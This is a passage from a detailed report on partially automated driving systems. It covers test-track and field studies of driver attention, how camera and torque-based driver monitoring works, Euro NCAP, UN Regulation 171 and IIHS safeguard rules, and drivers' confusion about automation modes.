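George and colleagues defined a reaction differently in the two modes, which may account for part of the difference in reaction time. The larger margin is harder to attribute to measurement, though the evidence for it is weaker. They also found that people felt more in control on runs where they had reacted later, so a driver's sense of control may be a poor guide to safety.

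Shared steering is close to what Victor and colleagues recommend. They argue that a car should either not depend on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. But shared steering gives up much of the convenience that makes hands-free systems attractive.

### Which way the limits of the method push the results

Staged failures come far more often than real ones, which makes drivers look better than they would be on the road. As in the vigilance experiments, people are more likely to catch a failure when failures are frequent. Wang's participants met six in one session. George's met one on every automated run, each of which lasted less than two minutes, and had been warned that the automation might cause collisions. The Volvo drivers waited a more realistic time, although the 16 with the manual had already seen their car drift out of its lane 15 minutes before the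 obstacle, and six of those 16 let it drift.

Researchers also choose failures that are hard to handle, which makes drivers look worse. Many real errors leave drivers more than three seconds to react, so multiplying 28% by the number of errors cars make would not give an accurate crash rate.

Participants know that someone is watching, which can bias the results in either direction. Most people probably pay more attention with a researcher in the car. Some experimenters add to this effect, as in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023), where they kept reminding drivers of other traffic while testing a drift into the oncoming lane. But participants also assume that nobody will let them get hurt. Two of the five manual readers who hit the bag said they had decided not to intervene, and some of the group commented that a crash in a controlled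 test probably wouldn't be dangerous. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other people do. In these experiments, the false sense of safety probably mattered more than the extra attention, so 28% may be too high.

It is hard to test how drivers respond to automation failures on real roads, because steering an unsuspecting driver towards a real hazard would be unethical. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* studied takeovers in ordinary traffic in Gothenburg, but the drivers were prompted to take over.

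Participants in these experiments use the automation for minutes or hours, while owners use it for months. The experiments therefore probably overestimate how well owners respond to rare failures. If half an hour without an error can outweigh explicit training, a year without one should build even stronger expectations. For common failures the bias is the opposite, because owners learn from experience where the system performs badly. Someone who commutes with it every day may know which bend it handles badly and still not know that it can't recognise an overturned vehicle.

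## How driver monitoring and operating limits work

In the Volvo experiments, a researcher triggered the reminders, but a car on sale has to do this by itself. Its driver monitoring system collects signals about the driver, applies rules to decide when those signals amount to inattention, and warns the driver or slows the car. A weakness in one step can undo the others. For example, an accurate camera achieves little if the rules let drivers look away for too long. Operating limits keep the automation away from roads and speeds it handles badly, so the driver has fewer failures to catch.

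### Sensing hands, heads and eyes

The simplest sensor measures torque, the twisting force that a driver's hands put on the steering wheel. The version of BlueCruise that requires hands on the wheel shows a visual warning after 15 seconds without torque. A torque sensor can't distinguish a hand from a weight strapped to the rim, and it can't detect where the driver is looking. The NTSB asked six carmakers that relied on torque alone to find a better method, and it considers one carmaker's response unacceptable. Some cars have touch-sensitive wheels, which detect the electrical effect of a hand on the rim. These wheels register even a light grip that applies no torque, but they can't detect where the driver is looking either.

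Cameras measure attention more directly. A typical camera lights the driver's face with infrared, which people can't see, so it works in the dark. Software finds the face and estimates which way the head is pointing, and also which way the eyes are pointing if it can detect the pupils. It assigns the gaze to a zone. Ford's zones include the windshield, the side windows, the infotainment screen, the instrument panel and the footwells, and only the windshield counts as attentive. The estimate can be wrong by up to about four degrees, or 2.6 inches at the bottom of the windshield.

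The software needs to track both the head and the eyes because some drivers look away by turning their head and others by moving only their eyes. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), which sets tests for the safety ratings of new cars in Europe, calls the first group "owls" and the second "lizards". A system that tracks only the head will miss a driver who reads a message without turning their head.

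Eye tracking is also easier to block. To score points with Euro NCAP, a system must work by day and night, on all skin tones, and with face masks and clear glasses. It is allowed to stop working if the driver has dark sunglasses, a hat, a long fringe, thick eyelash makeup or a hand at the top of the wheel, as long as it tells the driver within ten seconds. The carmaker supplies most of the evidence in a dossier, and a laboratory spot-checks it.

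Cameras can also measure eye closure. Euro NCAP counts a closure of one to two seconds as a microsleep and one of three seconds or more as sleep. But Ford did not design the Mach-E's camera system to detect drowsiness. The car's separate drowsiness alert relies on changes in how the driver steers, so it can't work while BlueCruise is steering.

Camera-based driver monitoring can fail to detect that a driver is looking at a phone held in certain positions. NTSB investigators had a man sit in a parked Mach-E and look at a phone he held at the top of the steering wheel. The system classified him as looking at the windshield, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone, it correctly classified him as looking at the instruments. The phone was in his line of sight to the road, and the camera on the steering column could not capture an object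 in that position.

Euro NCAP now awards cars points for detecting phones on drivers' knees, in their laps, on the dashboard and at several places around the wheel. But its test of phones held up against the windscreen leaves out the centre of the driver's view, roughly where the NTSB's volunteer held his phone.

### From a glance to a warning

When BlueCruise's five-second timer runs out, a message appears on the instrument panel. A chime sounds at the same time, or three seconds later if the driver is looking at the panel. A driver who still doesn't look up gets a continuous sound and an alert they can feel. Finally, the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a stop if it can't detect the lane lines.

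The rule for resetting the timer matters as much as the time limit. In nearly all cases, a forward look of 0.2 seconds resets Ford's timer to zero. A driver could look at a screen for 2.5 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for the whole trip without an alert, while watching the road only 7% of the time. In one of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated, the driver was alternating glances in a similar way and got no alert in the last five seconds before the crash.

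A rule that adds up glances would catch this pattern. Euro NCAP counts drivers as distracted once they have looked away for a total of ten seconds within any 30-second period, and the driver in this example would reach that total in about 11 seconds. The rule is still fairly permissive, because someone who looks away three times every 30 seconds, for 2.9 seconds each time, would stay within it.

Euro NCAP's current protocol also requires the driver's attention to return to the road for long enough to "fully interpret the road situation". According to the NTSB, the October 2025 version set this at two seconds, ten times as long as Ford's reset.

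Euro NCAP limits a single long look away to three to four seconds, while Ford allows five. The evidence favours a shorter limit. ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Those drivers were steering for themselves, so some of the extra risk probably came from drifting out of the lane or closing on the car ahead. Partial automation usually prevents both, but it doesn't make looking away any safer when the automation fails without warning.

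Even if a short limit is safer, warning drivers after two seconds of looking away would produce needless warnings, because attentive drivers also look at mirrors, signs and passengers. People who get many needless warnings may ignore them or turn them off. Euro NCAP therefore gives no points to a system that the driver can switch off with a single quick press. It also has people try each car on real roads, and its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) allows it to withhold points for a feature that drivers find seriously unacceptable.

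A car can also respond differently when the driver is inattentive. For full points, Euro NCAP requires the collision warning or the emergency braking to act at least 0.2 seconds earlier for a distracted driver than for an attentive one, and this setting must switch on within one second of the driver looking away. At 70 mph, a car travels about six metres in 0.2 seconds. The gain is small, but it doesn't depend on the driver responding to a reminder. Carmakers that provide this setting may let drivers silence the distraction warnings for the rest of a journey after acknowledging the first one, which could leave a driver with only the earlier collision warning or braking.

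### What the law requires

Carmakers can ignore Euro NCAP's rules and accept a lower rating, but UN Regulation 171 is binding on Level 2 systems that seek approval under it. Countries in the EU and elsewhere apply the regulation. Its original text, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. If the driver lets go of the wheel for five seconds, the car must prompt them to hold it. The prompt can wait up to ten seconds if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road.

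For a driver who looks away and never responds, the latest permitted times are as follows.

| Seconds since looking away | What the car must do |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | Request eyes on the road |
| 8 | Repeat the request more intensely, with a sound or a physical alert |
| 13 | Tell the driver to take control immediately |
| 18 | Begin bringing itself to a safe stop |

If this sequence ends in a stop more than once, the system must stay off until the driver restarts the car. The timings suit a driver who has fallen asleep or become ill, because the car can usually keep driving safely for another 18 seconds. They offer little protection from a hazard that appears during those seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h, a common motorway limit in Europe, travels about 650 metres.

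Regulation 171 also sets 0.2 seconds as the shortest look that can count as renewed attention, the same figure as Ford's, but it requires a longer look where the situation calls for one. It also requires carmakers to have a strategy for repeated short glances. Carmakers choose the strategy themselves, so two approved systems could treat the same driver quite differently.

A separate EU law has required a distraction warning in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, whether or not they have partial automation. The warning must work during manual driving as well as with the automation on. The United States has no equivalent standard. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA develop one with SAE International, but NHTSA replied that SAE International had shown little interest and that the agency could do the work alone.

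The rules differ most in how they treat short glances.

| | BlueCruise on the 2022 Mach-E | UN Regulation 171, original text | Euro NCAP, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longest single look away before a warning | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Look ahead that resets the timer | 0.2 seconds | At least 0.2 seconds | Long enough to interpret the road (2 seconds in the 2025 version) |
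| Repeated short glances | Not counted | Carmaker chooses a strategy | Limit of 10 seconds away in any 30 |

### The IIHS ratings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) runs the most detailed public test of these safeguards in the United States. Its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) describes how testers try to get around each car's driver monitoring. They cover the camera with foil, drape cheesecloth over the driver's face, strap an ankle weight to the steering wheel, and have the driver hold a phone-sized foam block. They run nearly every test three times and score the worst result.

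A system earns a good rating for monitoring if it can detect when the driver's eyes, head or hands are in the wrong place. To earn a good rating for reminders, it must alert the driver in two ways, such as a light and a sound, within 10 seconds. Within 20 seconds, it must add a third kind of alert or start slowing the car. If the driver never responds, the system should slow the car, call for help and stay off for the rest of the drive.

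IIHS also rates features other than driver monitoring. Under its criteria, the automation should not switch on if the driver is not wearing a seat belt or has turned off emergency braking. It should change lanes only when the driver starts or confirms the change. It should also stay on when the driver adjusts the steering, because drivers may learn not to touch the wheel if doing so switches the automation off.

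IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports ratings for 14 systems. None was rated good, one was acceptable (Lexus's Teammate), two were marginal and 11 were poor. PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024) identifies the marginal systems as GM's Super Cruise and a version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. BlueCruise and both of Tesla's systems were rated poor.

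A system can detect inattention quickly and still get a poor rating. BlueCruise gives its first alert after five seconds and a two-part alert by eight, within the ten that IIHS allows for a good rating. But it fails two of the six tests of safety features because a driver can turn off emergency braking before or while using it. Under IIHS scoring, those two failures limit a system to a marginal overall rating at best, however well it monitors the driver.

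The ratings are useful evidence of what misuse a system allows, but IIHS tests only in daylight and good weather, on straight roads, and its drivers take off their sunglasses for the eye-tracking tests. The results don't show how well the cameras work at night or whether drivers of better-rated cars crash less. The NTSB notes that Consumer Reports, which also rates these systems, judged some of the same cars differently, so experts don't yet agree on what a good safeguard is.

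IIHS published those results in March 2024, so they may not describe the software in current cars. Carmakers also have less reason to respond to them than to crash tests, because these results don't affect the institute's main awards. IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) lists the criteria for those awards as crash tests, headlights and crash prevention, and one of the two winners was a Tesla Model Y.

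### What the sensors don't measure

All these sensors measure where a driver's hands, head and eyes are, or how far the eyelids have closed, but no sensor in current cars measures whether the driver understands the scene ahead and is ready to act. The rules therefore use measurable substitutes. Euro NCAP treats a long enough look at the road as a sign that the driver has understood it, and IIHS treats empty hands as a sign that the driver could grab the wheel.

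These substitutes can rule out some drivers who aren't ready, since nobody can react to a hazard while asleep or reading a message, but they can't confirm that a driver is ready. A daydreaming driver with eyes forward and hands free would satisfy every rule described here, as would most of the Volvo drivers who crashed. Better cameras and stricter timers would therefore leave some failures uncaught, and the most reliable way to reduce the resulting harm is to have fewer failures.

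### How operating limits work

A carmaker can limit a system by place, speed or conditions. Geofencing, which limits it by place, relies on a detailed map and satellite positioning, as with Ford's Blue Zones. To apply limits by conditions, the car checks its own sensors. The system may not switch on, or may hand back control, if it can't detect lane markings or if heavy rain blocks a camera.

Operating limits can reduce crashes by lowering the automation's failure rate. In the earlier formula, the crash rate equals that failure rate times the share of failures the driver misses. Suppose a system fails dangerously once in 10,000 miles on motorways and once in 1,000 miles on other roads. Someone who uses it for 9,000 motorway miles and 1,000 other miles a year will face 1.9 failures on average, or 0.9 if it works only on motorways. The limit removes more than half the failures but only a tenth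 of the automated miles, without relying on the driver to pay more attention.

Limits can also turn silent failures into prompted takeovers. The car's map shows where the permitted road ends, so the car can warn the driver in advance. Without the limit, the driver might find out that the car can't handle a junction only when it makes a mistake there.

Operating limits also have drawbacks. The driver in this example now drives the other 1,000 miles by hand, so the limit improves safety only if driving by hand is safer than supervising the automation on those roads. Rarer failures may also make drivers less watchful. If this driver used to miss 10% of failures, the benefit disappears once they miss about 21%. A car that keeps changing modes can also cause mode confusion, in which the driver is mistaken about which mode the car is in or what that mode does. For example, a driver might not notice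 that hands-free operation has ended. Partly for this reason, Regulation 171 requires carmakers to prevent rapid switching between active and standby modes.

Ford's limits mainly restrict hands-free driving. In the hands-on mode, BlueCruise will drive at up to 113 mph on most roads with suitable lane markings. So the limits change how Ford monitors the driver more than they reduce the number of failures. The cap on hands-free driving is 80 mph, but the car's cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles above 65 mph. A cap of 65 mph or lower would have kept hands-free driving within the range where the car may slow for them.

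The NTSB praised the Blue Zones but criticised how BlueCruise handles speed. With the optional feature that follows speed limits, a driver can still choose to go 20 mph over the limit, even through roadworks. The board wants maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do, including its emergency braking.

Regulation 171 is stricter on several of these points. The system may not exceed the highest speed limit in the country, and drivers can't set it to exceed each posted limit by a fixed amount. It can start only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and both the monitoring and the emergency braking work. When the car detects that it has gone beyond its operating limits, it must alert the driver immediately and end its assistance in a controllable way.

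A car can enforce only the limits it can detect. Regulation 171 requires the carmaker to list the limits the system can't detect and justify to the approval authority why they don't make it unsafe. Some failures also happen well inside the system's operating limits. A map used to confirm that a road is a motorway can't show that a car has just broken down in the middle lane.

Regulators are now widening the limits. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules that let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, contrary to IIHS's recommendation. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026), drivers could take their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways but would have to keep them on it everywhere else, including in cities. The draft, which also strengthens the monitoring requirements,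 had reached formal review by April (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2026). A further proposal that month would allow hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

The draft relies on better monitoring to make up for more demanding driving. Norway's representative on the working party welcomed the better monitoring, but according to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, he warned that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car may bring these systems too close to automated driving.

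## How drivers behave on the road under monitoring

Once drivers get used to a car's alerts, they may watch the road more closely to avoid triggering them, or they may learn how much inattention the system allows and take advantage of it. Researchers study which happens by putting cameras and recorders in cars for weeks of ordinary driving.

The results cover three outcomes that people often conflate: whether drivers obey alerts, how long they watch the road, and how often they crash. Quick responses to alerts don't show that drivers are attentive or safe. A driver can satisfy a steering-wheel sensor by nudging the wheel while reading a message, and some drivers in the Volvo test-track experiments crashed even though they were watching the road.

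### A month in a borrowed Volvo

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) studied ten volunteers who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist steers and controls speed, but drivers must keep their hands on the wheel, and a torque sensor triggers a warning if they don't. The longer the volunteers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle electronics or let go of the wheel. With adaptive cruise control alone, which left the steering to them, they were no more disengaged than when driving manually.

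The best-known figures from this trial are in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). The corrected version reports that after a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. *Rinse and repeat*, by Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), reanalysed data from these ten drivers along with 19 others. In its results, the 17-fold figure compares Pilot Assist with manual driving, and the likelihood of taking both hands off the wheel rose about tenfold from the first two weeks.

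These drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of their Pilot Assist time in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two. This roughly tenfold increase was small in absolute terms. The analysed recordings from the last two weeks contain only about an hour of Pilot Assist, so 6.2% is less than four minutes for the whole group.

The 29 drivers covered about 8,600 miles of limited-access highway, mostly without automation. Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The researchers mainly measured visual-manual distraction, which includes handling a phone, using the car's screen, eating and grooming. The table shows the share of time drivers spent on these activities in the first and last two weeks.

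| Group | Hours with Pilot Assist | Distracted with Pilot Assist | Distracted when driving manually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the updates | 1.6, then 1.0 | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 12.1%, then 16.8% |
| After the first update | 2.4, then 0.6 | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 12.8%, then 9.6% |
| After both updates | 18.0, then 7.9 | 31.8%, then 33.7% | 15.2%, then 18.7% |

In the first two groups, drivers were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, and later more distracted. This fits the idea that people grow complacent as they learn to trust a system, but the evidence comes from very little driving. The pattern was different in the third group, which provides much more data. Those drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start, and the gap between Pilot Assist and manual driving was statistically significant only in the first two weeks.

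These figures don't show that the automation caused the distraction. A driver who wants to eat a sandwich may switch Pilot Assist on first, which could be safer than eating it while steering. The measure also counts holding a phone and pressing buttons on the steering wheel, neither of which requires looking away from the road.

Other studies have recorded where drivers look. For *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, Morando and colleagues recorded 16 Tesla owners. Immediately after switching on Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, the owners glanced down and at the centre screen more often, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. The vigilance decrement takes minutes to develop, so the owners seem more likely to have decided that they needed to watch the road less. Reagan and colleagues cite several more field studies, including Gaspar and Carney (2019), in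 which drivers using partial automation spent more time looking down or inside the car.

Some evidence is more favourable. AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* used a detection task, in which people respond to occasional signals while driving. The responses suggested a higher workload with Level 2 automation than without it, so drivers may have been paying more attention to the road. According to Reagan and colleagues, McDonnell and colleagues also found a higher workload with automation after drivers had practised for six weeks. Both results suggest that people can work hard at supervising when a researcher is testing them, but they are weaker evidence of how people behave on an ordinary commute.

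### What drivers learned from Autopilot's reminders

The most detailed evidence on how drivers adapt to alerts comes from *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024). Fourteen people who had never used partial automation each borrowed a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Together they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles.

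At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers only through torque on the steering wheel. A reminder began with a silent message and a flashing light on the centre screen. If the driver didn't respond, usually within about 15 seconds, the car added sounds. Finally, it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
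| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.5 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Drivers learned to stop reminders from escalating, but they also triggered more of them. By the fourth week, they were taking their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. In the seconds around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel had risen by 33 percentage points, and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving had risen by nine points.

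Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the system's timing and found "windows of opportunity" for other activities. This seems right, but drivers may have learned some of this from how the sensor worked. In the first week, most reminders went to people who already had a hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough for the sensor to register. Those drivers could easily have concluded that holding the wheel was pointless and that an occasional nudge was enough. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, argues similarly in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that people trained to nudge the wheel will do exactly that.

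The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the road, because the message appeared on the centre screen. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder, 56% during it and 74% afterwards. A warning shown there can prompt drivers to respond with their hands but also make them look away from the road.

It is harder to tell whether drivers became less attentive overall. Glances at places such as their laps rose by nine percentage points over the month, while glances at the centre screen fell by eight. Drivers may have looked at the road about as much as before, but shifted their other glances from an unfamiliar centre screen to their phones. The researchers also examined only the seconds around reminders, not whole trips, and couldn't code drivers' gaze for about a third of the reminders.

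The shift to shorter lapses may be good for safety. Multiplying the number of reminders by their estimated length gives a total that barely changed, from about 16 minutes per 1,000 miles in the first week to 17 in the fourth, but long sequences made up less of it. Long looks away are more dangerous than short ones, so drivers who replace an 18-second lapse with several three-second ones may be safer. But as IIHS points out, short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them have little value.

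### Do stricter alerts work better?

A good test would randomly assign drivers to lenient or strict alerts and follow them for months. The Volvo trial comes closest, because the second software update made the car's warnings escalate. The icon turned from amber to red, and repeating tones became more urgent if the driver still didn't steer.

Drivers with the escalating alerts were the most distracted of the three groups. However, the researchers had recruited them because they drove more on highways, and their training emphasised the benefits of the automation, whereas earlier drivers had heard more about its limits. Either difference could have outweighed any effect of the alerts.

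These drivers kept their hands off the wheel for shorter periods, averaging about four seconds, compared with 11 seconds for the original group in its last two weeks. Volvo told the researchers that it had intended this. But the update had also made it easier to steer without interrupting the automation, and the middle group almost never let go of the wheel even with the milder alerts. At most, the stricter alerts changed what drivers did with their hands, which was all the sensor could detect.

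Lockouts are the strictest response in these studies. In the Tesla trial, one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts and had fewer of them as the month went on. Mueller and colleagues regard lockouts as an effective deterrent, but the evidence is weak because it comes mainly from one driver and there was no comparison group. Some lockouts also seem to have begun with an honest mistake. In eight of the nine cases where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one was on the wheel when the reminders began.

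GM's hands-free system, Super Cruise, monitors drivers' attention with a camera rather than a torque sensor. In *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues from the University of Michigan and GM analysed data that 2,642 Cadillacs transmitted over 14 months. Drivers responded to 91% of attention reminders before the system escalated to a request to take over. Their follow-up study of 5,829 newer vehicles, *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, found a rate of 90%.

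This is strong evidence that most drivers obey camera-based reminders promptly. Reminders were also common. They occurred in 47% of the periods when drivers had Super Cruise on, and half of those periods lasted less than 2.6 minutes, which means there were at least five reminders per hour of use. The camera issued some of them because it had lost track of the driver's face.

About a third of the cars whose owners used Super Cruise had at least one lockout. A lockout can follow any ignored request to take over, and most requests came because the system had reached a limit, such as the end of a mapped road. A lockout therefore doesn't necessarily mean the driver was inattentive.

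The published results don't show whether Super Cruise drivers learned the timing of its alerts, as the Autopilot drivers had. The cars sent no video, so the researchers couldn't tell whether drivers kept watching the road after passing the camera's attention check or soon looked down again. Under a reset rule as lenient as Ford's, a driver could learn to glance up briefly, just as Autopilot drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

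Even when drivers respond properly, they don't always look steadily at the road. In *Drivers’ Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer studied 14 people who each drove a Cadillac for a month. In 5,514 miles of driving, the car's hands-free system, Super Cruise, handed back control 265 times. Drivers then took shorter looks at the road and switched repeatedly between it and the instrument panel, probably to find out what had happened. A clearer display might have let them keep their eyes on the road.

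### Letting drivers steer without switching the system off

A carmaker can try to keep drivers involved before their attention lapses by letting them make small steering adjustments, such as moving over to give a truck more room, without switching off the automation. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) compared owners of Ford and Nissan systems, which stay on when the driver steers within the lane, with owners of Tesla and GM systems, which at the time did not.

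IIHS publicised this work in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), but it was an online survey and nobody observed the owners driving. The 1,260 owners watched videos of their own make of car on a highway and answered questions about what they would do. In one video the road was clear, and in another the car passed a pickup truck and trailer close to the lane line. In a third, the truck swerved in and out of its lane before the car passed it.

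Ford and Nissan owners were 40% less likely than Tesla and GM owners to say they would have no hands on the wheel when the truck was close, and 48% less likely when it had been swerving. The two groups did not differ detectably on the clear road. Ford and Nissan owners were also 26% to 36% more likely, depending on the video, to say they would steer towards one side of the lane.

Few people in any group said they would pass the swerving truck with no hands on the wheel: 9% of Tesla owners, 11% of GM owners, 7% of Ford owners and 3% of Nissan owners. Ford owners were close to Tesla owners, so much of the difference between hands-free and hands-on systems came from Nissan, whose system requires hands on the wheel. With only two makes in each group, the survey can't separate the effect of the steering design from other differences between the brands and their customers.

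Most owners of all four makes also believed that their system stayed on when they steered. So if the design affects Tesla and GM owners, it must do so mainly through habit, without their noticing. Drivers in George and colleagues' simulator reacted faster when they shared the steering, so the idea is still promising, but it needs a road trial.

### Less hard braking with Super Cruise

Some of the best evidence in favour of partial automation comes from the same Cadillacs. LeBlanc and colleagues compared driving with Super Cruise on to driving manually or with adaptive cruise control, on the same stretches of highway and at a similar time of day. The odds of braking harder than 2.6 metres per second squared, about a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, were 1.7 times as high without Super Cruise. In their follow-up, hard braking was 37% less frequent with Super Cruise on in mostly free-flowing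 traffic, and 22% less frequent when traffic flowed freely only half the time. Drivers also changed lanes less than half as often with Super Cruise on.

Less hard braking with Super Cruise is a benefit if it means fewer close calls, but it doesn't show that drivers were attentive. Adaptive cruise control alone reduces the need for hard braking, whether or not the driver is watching the road. In similar Cadillacs without Super Cruise, it cut the odds of hard braking by 40% compared with manual driving, nearly the same as the 42% reduction with Super Cruise. The baselines differ slightly because the one for Super Cruise included some driving with cruise control, but automatic speed control probably accounts for most of the reduction.

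Hard braking is also an ambiguous sign of danger. An attentive driver brakes hard for a stopped truck, while a driver who never sees the truck doesn't brake at all. Inattention could therefore reduce hard braking and increase crashes.

Some hard braking may also occur just after the system switches off. Away from highway exits, hard braking was more common in the five seconds after a takeover request than in comparable driving. It is unclear from the data whether the driver or the car was braking. Hard braking was not more common when the request followed an attention reminder, which is mildly reassuring about drivers who had looked away.

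### Recording, easy roads and rare crashes

People in the Volvo and Tesla trials knew that cameras were recording them, which probably made them behave better than usual. The effect can't have been very strong, because one driver was still locked out 12 times. The drivers were also new to their cars, so some of the changes over the month may reflect getting used to the car rather than to the automation. A month is also too short to show what habits owners eventually settle into. The Super Cruise studies avoid these problems by following owners in their own cars without cameras, but this means researchers can't see what the drivers were doing.

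Drivers also choose when to use automation, and they used Super Cruise more at night, in dry weather, outside cities and in free-flowing traffic. This suggests that many owners respect the system's limits, but it makes simple comparisons with manual driving misleading. Interstates, for example, carry 26% of the miles driven in the United States but have only 10% of the crashes (Cicchino, 2024, *Convenience or safety system?*). Comparing automated and manual driving on the same roads at the same times of day removes much of this bias, but it can't fully account for drivers who switch the system off when they see trouble ahead.

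Researchers also have to estimate the crash risk from inattention. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model of where drivers looked around the time they switched Autopilot off, based on 290 occasions. Researchers can use its realistic pattern of glances to estimate risk, but they would also need to know how often the car fails and what it does when it fails.

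Field studies have been far too small to compare crash rates directly. Across the two Super Cruise studies, owners drove about 4.5 million miles with the system on, and no car sent the automatic notification that follows a serious crash. The true rate of such crashes could still plausibly be as high as one per 1.5 million miles. The comparison Cadillacs without Super Cruise had no such crashes on the same kinds of road either. To have a good chance of detecting a 20% reduction in crashes, a study would need about 350 crashes in the comparison group alone.

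## What drivers believe their cars can do

Some drivers in the Volvo test-track experiments crashed while watching the road, apparently because they expected the car to deal with the obstacle. That expectation is a form of mode confusion, which includes mistakes about what a mode does as well as about which mode is active.

Drivers can be wrong about which mode the car is in or about what that mode can do. *Adaptive automation* describes the simplest case, in which a driver believes the automation is on when it is off, or the reverse. Another driver may know that hands-free mode is on but wrongly think it will always stop for a broken-down truck. A clearer icon might help the first driver, but it won't help the second, who reads the icon correctly and expects too much. Much of the early research on mode confusion concerned aircraft cockpits, but both mistakes occur in cars.

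### Four modes in ten minutes

The following trip is invented, in a car with a hands-free system similar to BlueCruise.

| Minutes | What happens | Mode | What the driver must do | What changes on the display |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 3 | The car is on a mapped interstate | Hands-free | Watch the road | Hands-free icon is on |
| 3 to 5 | The mapped stretch ends | Hands required | Watch and hold the wheel | A different icon replaces it |
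| 5 to 8 | Lane markings disappear at roadworks | Cruise control only | Watch and steer | Steering icon turns from green to grey |
| 8 to 10 | The driver brakes for a merging car | Manual | Steer and control speed | Set speed disappears |

On a straight road, the car may feel much the same when it stops steering, because it keeps going straight for a moment. But at 70 mph, a car pointing one degree off course can drift from the centre of its lane to the line in under two seconds. A driver who missed the grey icon in minute 5 could therefore leave the lane while glancing at a phone. In minute 9, a driver who thinks cruise control is still on may wait for the car to slow behind traffic, which it won't do.

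Believing that the automation is off when it is on can also cause trouble. For example, the car might speed up to its set speed on an exit ramp after the vehicle ahead moves away. But believing that the automation is on when it is off is usually worse, because then neither the driver nor the car is doing the task. The driver may also stop getting attention reminders, since no US standard requires them during manual driving.

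### Clearer displays and fewer modes

Drivers often misread the displays that show what their car's automation is doing. In an experiment described in IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 80 people watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes-Benz E-Class, where a steering-wheel icon turns from green to grey when lane centering stops. Most people without training struggled to tell when it had stopped. Many who received a brief explanation of the icons did better, though they often couldn't say why it had stopped. Most people in both groups struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the car to detect. The volunteers only had to watch and answer questions, so people who are also driving would probably miss more.

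Another remedy is to have fewer modes. Eom and Lee (2015), in *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles*, had 40 people drive in a simulator with versions of cruise control that had three, four or five modes. After each of ten events, such as another car cutting in, the drivers said which mode they thought the system was in, first without looking at the display and then after looking.

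| Modes | Wrong without looking | Wrong after looking | Thought cruise control was active when it wasn't, without looking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five | 16.5% | 10% | 5% |
| Four | 16.5% | 8% | 3% |
| Three | 4.5% | 1% | 3% |

Drivers made far fewer mistakes with three modes than with five, and all 40 preferred the three-mode version. But the last column, calculated from the experiment's counts, shows much less improvement in the most dangerous mistake. More than half of the mistakes with five modes were mix-ups between several kinds of standby, which the three-mode design merged. Such a mix-up might lead a driver to press the wrong button, which matters less than waiting for a car to brake when its cruise control is off.

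Looking at the display didn't always help. When the system had five modes, drivers confused one kind of standby with another more often after looking. Eom and Lee attribute this partly to the similar orange and red text.

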